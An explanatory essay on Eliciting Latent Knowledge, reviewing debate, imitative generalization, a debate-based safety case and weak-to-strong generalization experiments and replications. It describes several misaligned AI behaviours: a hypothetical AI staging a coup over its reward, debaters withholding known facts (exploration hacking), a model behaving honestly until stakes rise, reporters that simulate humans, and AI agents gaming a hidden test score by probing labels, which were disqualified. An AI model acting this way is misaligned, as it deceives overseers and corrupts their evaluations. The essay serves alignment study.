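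Given enough time, the assistants might be able to explain every plan. Christiano and colleagues base their counterexample on the amount of computation this would take. Gradient descent builds the predictor's model of the world out of whatever small changes improve its predictions, while people and their assistants make changes that they understand. There is no particular reason why both processes should reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. The researchers give the example of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful AlphaFold could well take much less computation than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds the way it does.

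The competitiveness requirement limits how much computation the assistants can use, so they may run out before people know as much as the predictor. Training could then still produce a bad reporter that simulates a person who has learned all the science possible within that limit.

### Adopting the model that predicts best

The idea behind imitative generalization is that if gradient descent can find things that science can't feasibly find, perhaps people could use something like it to choose their own beliefs. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes explains a simplified version that came out of work with Christiano at OpenAI, and describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

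Her example is a set of dog photos to be sorted by breed, by people who don't know the breeds. In the labeled photos every husky stands on snow, but in the new photos some stand on grass. "A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a photo with many white pixels in its lower half" both fit the labeled photos. A neural network might well learn the rule about white pixels, which a person would find absurd. Imitative generalization uses that human reaction. It searches for a set of written instructions, z, in four steps:

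1. Train a model to predict how plausible people would find any given z.
2. Train another to predict how likely a person following z would think each label y is for a photo x.
3. Search for the z with the highest score, log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over the labeled photos.
4. Give the winning z to people, have them label new photos with it, and train a model on those labels.

If both rules lead people to the right label on every training photo, the sum is the same for both, and the choice depends on which rule people find more plausible. If they find the rule about fluffy dogs 1,000 times more plausible, its first term is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9, so that rule is chosen.

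In the SmartVault, z would be a change to how people model the world, and changes would score higher if they helped people predict the footage. An operator would then use the highest-scoring model to run the vault and label the results. Christiano and colleagues mention that an unusual form of debate might serve the same purpose, with the debaters proposing whole models and the training data being used to choose between them.

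Writing z in a form that people can use is hard. A text containing everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long, and it is unclear how anyone would put protein folding into words. Barnes suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then use the network without following every calculation. But this brings back a version of the original problem, because a note that calls the snow detector a husky detector works well on the training photos. The hope is that people would reject the note after seeing that ears, tail and coat contribute nothing to the supposed husky detector. That seems likely enough for dogs, but people would have less basis for judging the notes if the network modeled something they understand poorly.

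Christiano and colleagues again assume that these difficulties can be overcome. Their counterexample is that the model that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Ideally, the search would add some transistor physics to the human picture of the world and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, it would discard those variables, or keep their names but change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. People using the new model could then predict the footage very well and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. This problem is called an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world.

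People might still work out how the new model relates to the old concepts, and this could be much easier than discovering the model. Christiano and colleagues compare the task to understanding the code of the simulation that humanity lives in, after aliens hand it over along with the program that turns its output into video. Working out the code from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding the parts that correspond to people and furniture might take only a few years, since researchers could watch the code run. However, Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognizing the right correspondence in any model, and trusting people to know it when they see it doesn't provide one. Searching for a correspondence that gives the expected answers on labeled cases may produce a human simulator.

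Even under these generous assumptions, a narrower form of the original question remains. People have a model that makes excellent predictions, but they still need to find how it represents the diamond. The 2021 ELK report calls this problem ontology identification and leaves open whether it makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

### How much of the argument is about cost

The case against AI-assisted science depends heavily on competitiveness. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a forum post from August 2022, objects to this reliance. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, another name for the amplification scheme.) Its author had assumed that the ELK report contained a fundamental objection to both methods, but on rereading found only that they might use too much computation. The post points out that this hardly seems to matter in the SmartVault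 story, since the owner of such a valuable diamond can afford to spend more on guarding it.

The objection to the story is fair. The post's best guess is that Christiano and colleagues care about competitiveness because it matters in the real world. The report supports that reading, since the requirement is aimed at developers who would otherwise deploy the unsafe system. Extra spending also doesn't guarantee that the assistants can explain every plan. Ten times the budget might let them explain 15 of the last 20, but a developer could spend the same money on a stronger predictor, which would find new plans they can't explain.

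Still, a developer who spends much more, or settles for a weaker predictor, may never meet a plan that the assistants can't explain. The counterexample shows only that nobody can currently promise this while staying competitive. Christiano and colleagues would also accept a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn, but they don't see how such an argument would go.

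Leaving the worst-case standard aside, the gap between science and gradient descent seems to exist already for perception, since nobody can write down everything a vision model knows. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect it. The theory of debate usually treats AI as having more computing power than its judge, enough to solve problems in PSPACE. But if an efficient Turing machine, possibly a quantum one, can simulate any physical computer, then no AI is likely to solve the worst cases of even much easier classes of problem. When a system like AlphaFold appears to do so, it has probably learned something about the particular cases that nature produces. On this view, an AI's advantage over people is largely that it has learned facts they haven't, and the ELK argument depends on this kind of advantage.

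The weaker step in the argument is from "the predictor knows things that people can't learn" to "one of those things is that the diamond is gone". The predictor might need knowledge that can't be explained to people to forecast how a transistor will fail, but still represent the theft in a way that an assistant could find and explain. Nobody has shown that the facts people most need to know are usually ones they can't learn. Christiano and colleagues need only one plausible case where this happens, but someone deciding how to train their next model would want to know how often it does.

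### Short facts and short arguments

One could reply that debate should be good at this, because the fact that matters in the SmartVault can be stated in one sentence. Anyone who believed "There is a screen in front of the camera" would reject the plan, so a debater rewarded for getting the plan rejected has a strong incentive to mention the screen.

A fact that is short to state may have no short argument behind it. Debate should work well if the action list contains a step that lowers a screen, because the debater can point to that step and the judge can check it. But suppose the predictor gives a screen a high probability only because of a huge network of variables fitted to years of footage. The debater would then have to show that this network is a good account of reality, and also that a certain pattern in it means "screen". Showing what the pattern means is ontology identification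 again. A judge could refuse any plan whose supporting argument they can't follow, which would keep the diamond safe but also reject good plans that are too complicated to explain.

Debate can therefore elicit knowledge that a model can argue for in steps a judge can check. Barnes and Christiano had similarly distinguished knowledge from reasoning from knowledge based on many examples. How much knowledge debate misses depends on the subject. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect this limit to be a particular problem in AI research, where an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work may be hard to defend by deduction. They add that even when a model can turn such knowledge into an argument, the tree of subclaims might be very large.

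### Relying on weaker AIs

Another reply is that nobody has to solve ELK for superhuman AI yet. Developers could train only weaker systems, whose work people can check with the help of debate or similar methods, and then use those systems to solve the rest of alignment. Christiano and colleagues list this as one of two hopes held by people who are optimistic about alignment in practice, the other being that ELK will turn out to be easy. They don't argue that this plan will fail, but they think that knowing where ELK breaks down would help developers judge how far to trust debate in the meantime.

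Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote out in detail what this plan would require. Their paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent, slightly better than people, that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline datacenter for about 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacenter. They would have to defend four claims:

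1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
2. When debaters play that well, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because developers keep debating the system's actions and retraining it on the results.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

This plan tries to make the tie between the two reporters matter less, without resolving it. Debate covers every answer and action during use, so the developers no longer rely on the model generalizing from easy cases to hard ones that nobody judges. The fourth claim is meant to deal with the cases that debate itself gets wrong, like the last 20 plans in the example.

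Suppose the error rate is 2% and the agent takes 200 important actions in a run. It makes four errors on average, and Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that each one does as much damage as possible. The agent is very unlikely to sabotage the research if that takes 50 bad actions, but if it takes three, the safety case fails. The safety case works only in low-stakes settings, where the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the time before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The SmartVault isn't such a setting, because a single bad plan loses the diamond. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings.

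UK AISI posted a version of the paper that condenses the requirements for debate. If developers combined debate with a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees about exploration, they would have a training objective that rewards what they want. Progress on these requirements has been uneven.

The exploration guarantees are meant to prevent exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, both debaters might know that the camera is hacked but never mention it, so the judge never gets a chance to reward either of them for saying so. This problem is close to ELK itself, because the developers need to know whether the models are withholding knowledge. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain such guarantees, and they strongly expect to need new methods that look inside the model.

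Good play is also hard to reach by training. Guan and Hou's small models failed to settle into the intended strategies of prover-estimator debate, the protocol intended for the safety case. Lechner and colleagues argue that most theory leaves out this problem by assuming the debaters already know how the judge decides. When they modeled debaters who have to learn this from verdicts, they found cases in which opposing debaters could never learn the right answers but cooperating debaters could, after a fixed number of mistakes.

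*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes some progress on obfuscated arguments. Its protocol is simpler than prover-estimator debate and has a stronger guarantee, based on strategies that are best whatever the opponent does. But it handles only the same class of sufficiently stable problems.

Human input may be the hardest requirement. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to average out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. A result from Lechner and colleagues is less reassuring, though it is a worst-case result. In ordinary online learning, if the feedback is wrong in k rounds, a good learner makes about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly than k. On some problems in learning from debate, a learner would make only d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. With d = 10, each wrong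 verdict could cause several mistakes or more, depending on the constant. It isn't known how many realistic problems behave this way.

The experiments don't fill these gaps yet. Kenton and colleagues warn that their results on mathematics may not carry over to tasks whose outputs people struggle to evaluate, which are the tasks that matter most for ELK. They also can't fully explain why accuracy under debate levels off below that of a model trained on the true answers. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues judged that their argument was not strong with the techniques then available. Later work makes parts of it look stronger, but the exploration guarantees and the human input are still missing.

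### Debates that rely on a reporter

In much of the discussion, ELK is a problem that debate might solve. Christiano and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which debate needs a solution to ELK.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI called Cakey, which developers train only to make delicious cakes. Once it is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces people to give every cake the top score. To avoid this, the researchers would use imitative generalization and amplification to search for instructions that let an assisted person bake cakes as good as Cakey's. The best instructions might be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". They would then need ELK to translate the simulation into facts that people care about, such as whether anyone in it is alive. Assisted people could use those facts to score possible futures, and developers could train a safer AI on the scores.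 The researchers think much of the plan's difficulty lies in the ELK step.

They also consider a person choosing which possible future version of themselves to trust with later decisions. One version might exist if the AI locks the door tonight, and another if it doesn't. Two AI systems could debate the choice, and the person could judge arguments about which version had been treated better. But neither the person nor the debaters can observe the two futures, so each debater would have to support its predictions by querying the AI's predictor through an ELK reporter.

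The same could happen in the debate about the vault. The tree of 81 small questions was useful because a person could answer each of them without help. If one of them is about what the predictor expects to happen behind the screen, the person can't answer it, and splitting the question further may not help. An honest reporter would answer it immediately. If the reporter is a human simulator, both debaters can quote it accurately and the judge will still believe the diamond is safe.

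## Weak-to-strong generalization as an experimental version of the problem

Whether training produces a direct translator or a human simulator is hard to test in the cases that matter, because people can't score a reporter whose answers they can't check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) got around this by replacing the person with a small language model, which supervised a much larger one on questions whose answers the researchers knew. The small model got many of these questions wrong, so the researchers could see whether the large model reported its latent knowledge or repeated its supervisor's mistakes.

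### The setup and the score

A language model first learns by predicting large amounts of text, which is called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it, meaning that they train it a little further on a particular task. The experiment uses three fine-tuned models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that the researchers fine-tune on true labels. It then labels a new set of examples, mistakes included.
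2. The strong student is a much larger pretrained model that they fine-tune on the supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is another copy of the large model that they fine-tune on true labels. It stands for what the large model can do when somebody teaches it properly.

All three then answer the same test questions. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

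PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that does only as well as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%. If the student does worse than its supervisor, the PGR is negative.

In one experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a version of DINO, a vision model that learns from images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The student it supervised reached 64.2%, and the same DINO model reached 74.9% with true labels. The student therefore gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%.

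PGR does not measure how accurate the student is. Burns and colleagues also tried a less capable DINO model, which reached 60.7% accuracy under AlexNet's supervision and 63.7% with true labels. Its PGR was about 58%, even though it got fewer photographs right than the other student.

### The 2023 results

The main experiments used language models related to GPT-4, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer (reward modeling).

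Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language datasets, PGR was above 20% even with tiny supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, and fell as the student grew. On reward modeling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Reward modeling is the task closest to how developers train assistants, and Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

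Calling that last result a failure is a little odd, since a reward model is supposed to learn what people want, and a student that reproduced its supervisor's preferences exactly would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues have in mind a supervisor who wants the right thing but can't tell which reply provides it, such as a person comparing two programs with a million lines of code each. It isn't clear how many of the small models' mistakes on this dataset were of that kind.

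They attribute the positive results to salience. Pretraining has already given the large model a good representation of, say, whether a review is favorable, so the labels only have to indicate that this is the concept wanted. This matches the case in the earlier two-feature example where the truth has the larger scale, except that the labels here contain mistakes, so copying the supervisor would fit them better than reporting the truth.

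Burns and colleagues tried to help the student disagree with its supervisor by adding a term to the training loss. Let f(x) be the student's probability that the answer to question x is yes, and f_w(x) the supervisor's. Let f̂(x) be the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The confidence loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. This is the same as training the student on one blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x).

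Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of yes at 10% and the student puts it at 80%, which rounds to 1. With α = 0, training pulls the student toward 10%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, so the student's answer barely changes. For the largest students, Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training, and from then on the target is on the student's side of 50%, whatever probability the supervisor gives. The supervisor's labels matter most at the start, when they show the student what the task is. After that, the student mainly reinforces its own answers.

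With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were closer in size, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

The confidence loss is a regularizer that favors confident answers, so it helps only if the student is more confident about the truth than about what its supervisor would say. It also requires knowing in advance what fraction of answers should be yes. The threshold for rounding moves so that exactly half the answers in each batch round to yes, because the researchers had balanced the datasets that way. The owner of a SmartVault doesn't know what fraction of plans involve tampering, so they would have no such basis for setting the threshold.

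Two other methods helped on some tasks. Bootstrapping uses a chain of models, each of which labels data for a slightly larger one. It improved PGR on chess, where small steps in model size had worked better than large ones, but gave only small gains on the language datasets and none on reward modeling. Generative fine-tuning trains the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which reply people preferred, to make the relevant concepts more salient. It raised PGR on reward modeling by roughly 10 to 20 points. Generic regularizers, including dropout and stronger weight decay, didn't significantly improve results in preliminary tests, which suggests that making the labels harder to fit isn't enough.

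### How the experiment maps onto ELK

Burns and colleagues describe their setup as a general methodology for studying problems like ELK. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

| In the experiment | In ELK |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | The person who labels the footage |
| The large model's pretrained network | Predictor |
| Strong student's answers | Reporter |
| Strong ceiling | Direct translator |
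| A student that copies its supervisor exactly | Human simulator |

The labels in the central ELK case are all correct, but the weak supervisor also labels questions that are too hard for it, so some of its labels are wrong. This makes the student's task harder in one way, because training penalizes correct answers when the labels are wrong. It is also easier in another, because the training data includes hard questions of the same kind as the test questions, many of them correctly labeled.

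Burns and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that looks more like the SmartVault. They fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles and tested them on hard ones, measuring difficulty by the puzzles' Elo ratings against human players. Models trained only on puzzles rated below a cutoff of between 800 and 1300 improved on the test set as a whole. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as the same models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Results were better on language datasets, where large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full test. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear whether this easy-to-hard setup or their main weak-to-strong setup is more relevant to supervising superhuman models. The easy-to-hard setup is surely more relevant to ELK, and it has had much less attention.

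PGR is also an average, while ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case. Suppose that out of 1,000 plans for the vault, the supervisor judges 700 correctly, the ceiling 950 and the student 900. The PGR is 200/250, or 80%, as good as the best 2023 result on the language datasets, but the student misjudges 100 plans. If those mistakes are random, the owner still has a decent alarm. The PGR would also be 80% if the mistakes were all on plans with well-hidden tampering, and then the student would be a human simulator in the cases that matter most.

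The vault's search procedure favors plans that fool the reporter, whereas the test questions in weak-to-strong experiments aren't chosen to fool the student. Burns and colleagues list robustness to this kind of optimization pressure among their open questions.

Computing PGR requires the true labels. Burns and colleagues used them to compare methods many times, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets to limit overfitting. A developer facing ELK can't compare methods this way on questions people can't check, so they would have to choose a method using other questions and trust that the choice carries over.

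Another concern, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, is that the large models had already read a lot of human text about these tasks. Simple science questions like those in one of the datasets are very likely to appear in the pretraining data, together with their answers. On many tasks, showing the largest models five solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them, which suggests that the knowledge was hardly latent. The predictor's knowledge of a new attack on the camera would be different, since no person has ever written it down. The vision experiment shows that the effect can occur without leakage, because DINO had never seen a classification label and still outperformed AlexNet. But categories such as dog breeds are visible in the images themselves, and a fact about hidden tampering may be much harder to pick out.

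The alignment plan that Burns and colleagues sketch assumes that newly pretrained models are highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so won't set out to deceive their trainers. They say this assumption needs checking, and a worst-case solution to ELK can't rely on it. A model with goals of its own might achieve an excellent PGR by giving honest answers for as long as training rewarded them, then do something else once the stakes were high.

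Another difference is that future models may be far better at imitating people than the 2023 students were at imitating small models. This has led to separate experiments on how students copy errors.

### Replications on newer models

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, replicated the basic effect using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover.

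The improvements over plain training have held up less well. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of EleutherAI's 21 datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant in a test that took the size of the differences into account (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit at this scale. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that the confidence loss could do harm. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, it gave a PGR of 61% on science questions but −11% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where plain training had a positive PGR. With a stronger supervisor, the BoolQ figure was 33%.

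Mathematics is harder for the method than yes-or-no questions, because the student has to produce an answer rather than just recognize one. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested DeepSeek models on two sets of mathematics problems. Students did worse than their teachers when the models gave only a final answer, but better when the models wrote out their reasoning, though on the easier set the gain was only from 74.8% to 75.2%, with a ceiling of 80.4%.

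#### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the supervisor labels data of the same kind that it trained on. A person watching footage of a kind of attack they have never seen is in a worse position. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar situation by training a supervisor on ordinary photographs and having it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

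Using a group of supervisors trained from different random starting points was more successful. The student first learns from examples on which all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one, without seeing any true labels. In tests on unfamiliar images and text, this method beat the best alternatives by more than 30%.

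This works because the supervisors make different mistakes. But in the SmartVault, everyone who watches the footage from a hacked camera will agree that the diamond is safe, so the method would treat this case as one of the easy examples and train on it first.

#### What pretraining contributes

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when the effect appears during pretraining. They took 154 snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another, and gave each snapshot the same weak supervision on two reward-modeling tasks. The earliest snapshots failed to outperform their supervisors. Later ones succeeded, and after that the results leveled off and fluctuated. So a large student network isn't enough unless it has already learned something useful.

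Snapshots also did better when a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could more easily read the relevant concept from them. For one model and task, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in performance. This fits the idea of salience, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the student in these experiments was itself a linear classifier on top of a frozen network. We would expect a linear probe on the same network to predict its accuracy. The experiments also can't separate leakage from more general learning, since both increase as pretraining goes on.

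#### Choosing which labels to trust

Burns and colleagues tried discarding the labels that the supervisor was least confident about, and found that this helped only when the labels were very bad. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a small network on questions with known answers to predict, from the supervisor's activations, whether the supervisor's answer is right. They then apply this network to the supervisor's labels on other questions and train the student only on the labels that score highest.

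The results are close to those of training on true labels. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, the filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from true ones in five of eight pairings of models, better in one and worse in two. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which starts from the student's score before fine-tuning and not from the supervisor's score. The choice makes a large difference, as one of their pairings shows when PGR is worked out from the same scores. The supervisor is the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scores 52.6%, and the student has 14 billion parameters:

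| Student's training | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 78% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 97% | 87% |
| Weak labels that score highest for trust | 87.1% | 100% | 101% |
| True labels | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |

The student has a PGR of 78% before any training on the supervisor's labels. A high PGR for a modern model on familiar questions may therefore be very weak evidence of what the supervision contributed.

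On chess puzzles, some students outperformed the ceiling. The 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on filtered labels, compared with 39.9% after training on the same number of true ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student solved 43.6%, so most of the gain came from which puzzles it saw. A chain of progressively larger models, as in the 2023 bootstrapping experiments, reached 48.2%. Burns and colleagues hoped that the ceiling would represent everything the strong model knows, but here a student did better with fewer correct labels, which is a problem for treating the ceiling as a direct translator.

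The trust function would be hard to use for ELK itself. It reads the supervisor's activations, which aren't available when the supervisor is human. It also has to learn from questions with known answers, and it became less reliable when the researchers moved it between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. For ELK, it would have to recognize bad labels on questions that nobody can check, which raises the original generalization problem again.

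#### Automating the search for methods

AI agents achieved the highest PGR on a deliberately difficult test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in judging which of two chat replies is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

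One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence of uncertain quality. It estimates how often the supervisor is right on each kind of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the strong model assigns a 70% chance to reply A being better, and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the odds for A become (0.7/0.3) × (0.4/0.6), or about 1.56, and the student trains on a 61% chance that A is better. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, that chance falls to 21%. The method then repeats these steps with the trained student in place of the original strong model.

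The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR computed from hidden true labels, so they could tune against the test set. ELK provides no such score. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the true label. On a coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student's knowledge. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, adds that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

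Results on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' best method from chat to mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to its settings. According to Anthropic, PGR was 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was about double that of the human-tuned methods. Another leading method from the agents reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding, where the strong model's answers without training were much poorer.

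Wen and colleagues also tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and preference data. (Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but several others had scored higher.) The method improved results by half a point, which is within the noise. The model's own leanings on this data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model had the knowledge but they failed to elicit it, because they only asked it to choose A or B without letting it reason first.

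## When a strong model copies its supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues would expect ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels to produce an exact copy of the supervisor if training data were unlimited. That copy would be their experiment's version of the human simulator. Their student models were trained on limited data, with few passes through it, and copied only some of the supervisor's mistakes.

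### Learning the task before the mistakes

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, well before the student had seen every example once. Ordinary overfitting comes from repeated examples, but each example here was new, so the student was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that recurred across examples.

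To estimate the damage, Burns and colleagues stopped training when the student's accuracy on the true labels peaked. This raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language datasets and about 5 on reward modeling. This method requires the true labels; stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels doesn't, but it recovered only about 5 of the 15 points.

Agreement between student and supervisor is another way to measure copying. Suppose the supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that agreed with it only when it was right would agree on at most 70% of questions, so 80% agreement means at least 10% of the student's answers are copied mistakes. In the 2023 experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own answers, reduced agreement mainly on questions the supervisor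 got wrong. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. One possible reason is that larger models represent the truth more clearly. Another is that a small model's mistakes are strange, and a large model has not already learned to predict them. The first explanation would also apply to human supervisors, but the second would not, because large language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including people's mistakes.

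### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, no rule about the questions can predict them, and the student's best strategy is to give the true answer, which matches 800 labels. If the mistakes are on the 200 longest questions, the rule "give the true answer, but reverse it when the question is long" matches all 1,000. The labels are 80% accurate in both cases, but training rewards the student for learning the mistakes only in the second case.

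Burns and colleagues tested this by flipping enough true labels to match a weak model's error rate. In different versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on questions where a strong model trained on the true labels was least confident or most confidently right. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between versions. Students learned to copy the errors on long questions much faster than they learned to copy a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

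In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was only slightly more accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones containing random mistakes, the student was much more accurate than its labels. They also added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so training had removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

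A person who watches SmartVault footage will make random and systematic mistakes. They will sometimes press the wrong button, which is close to random noise. They will also believe a looped camera feed, which is a systematic mistake because anyone who saw the feed would believe it.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's opinion, followed by "What do you think?", so the student could simply copy the answer. Mean PGR fell to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, from about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but if the student's most confident answer is the one it copied, the loss reinforces that answer.

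A model that predicts people very well may be able to work out a real supervisor's verdict almost as easily as if it were written in the question, so Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic. A PGR of 80% from a student that is bad at imitating its supervisor is weak evidence of how a student that is good at it would perform. Making the labels harder to imitate doesn't seem to be enough. When the researchers added random noise to the weak labels, students copied the labels less closely, especially early in training, but their final performance didn't improve.

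*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using a model's ability to predict evaluators. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight behind each example was. When they use the model, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would want. But no ideal evaluator labeled any of the training data, so the model has to extrapolate from worse evaluators to better ones. It might arrive at an evaluator who knows everything the model knows, or at an extremely careful person who would still believe the camera, since the available labels could fit both.

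### What a copying student still represents

Copying a supervisor's errors affects a model's answers more than its internal representations. On a selection of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on the original strong model using true labels, and it averaged 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on true ones, the probe reached 78%, closing 60% of that gap. It was also clearly more accurate than the weakly fine-tuned model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the truth easier to read from the model's activations, even though its answers didn't fully reflect it.

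This supports the idea that weak labels work by making a concept more salient. But the probe needed true labels to find the concept, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same training also made the supervisor's opinion easier to read. In a model that predicts people well, training could make both more salient.

### How disagreement limits the gain

Several theories try to explain when a student will outperform its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the gain to the student's misfit, meaning its remaining error on the weak labels after training:

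student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Errors here are average squared differences. Training finds the function closest to the supervisor's among all those the student can learn. The inequality follows from a version of Pythagoras' theorem if this set of learnable functions contains the true function and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when training changes only a network's last linear layer.

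The two features from the earlier example show what the inequality implies. Let t be the truth and b a person's belief, each +1 or −1, and suppose they agree in 80% of cases. The person's labels are b. If the student can use only t, the best-fitting multiple of t is 0.6t, which always has the correct sign. If it can also use b, the best fit is b itself.

| Inputs the student can use | What it learns | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
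|---|---|---|---|---|
| t only | 0.6t | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| t and b | b | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

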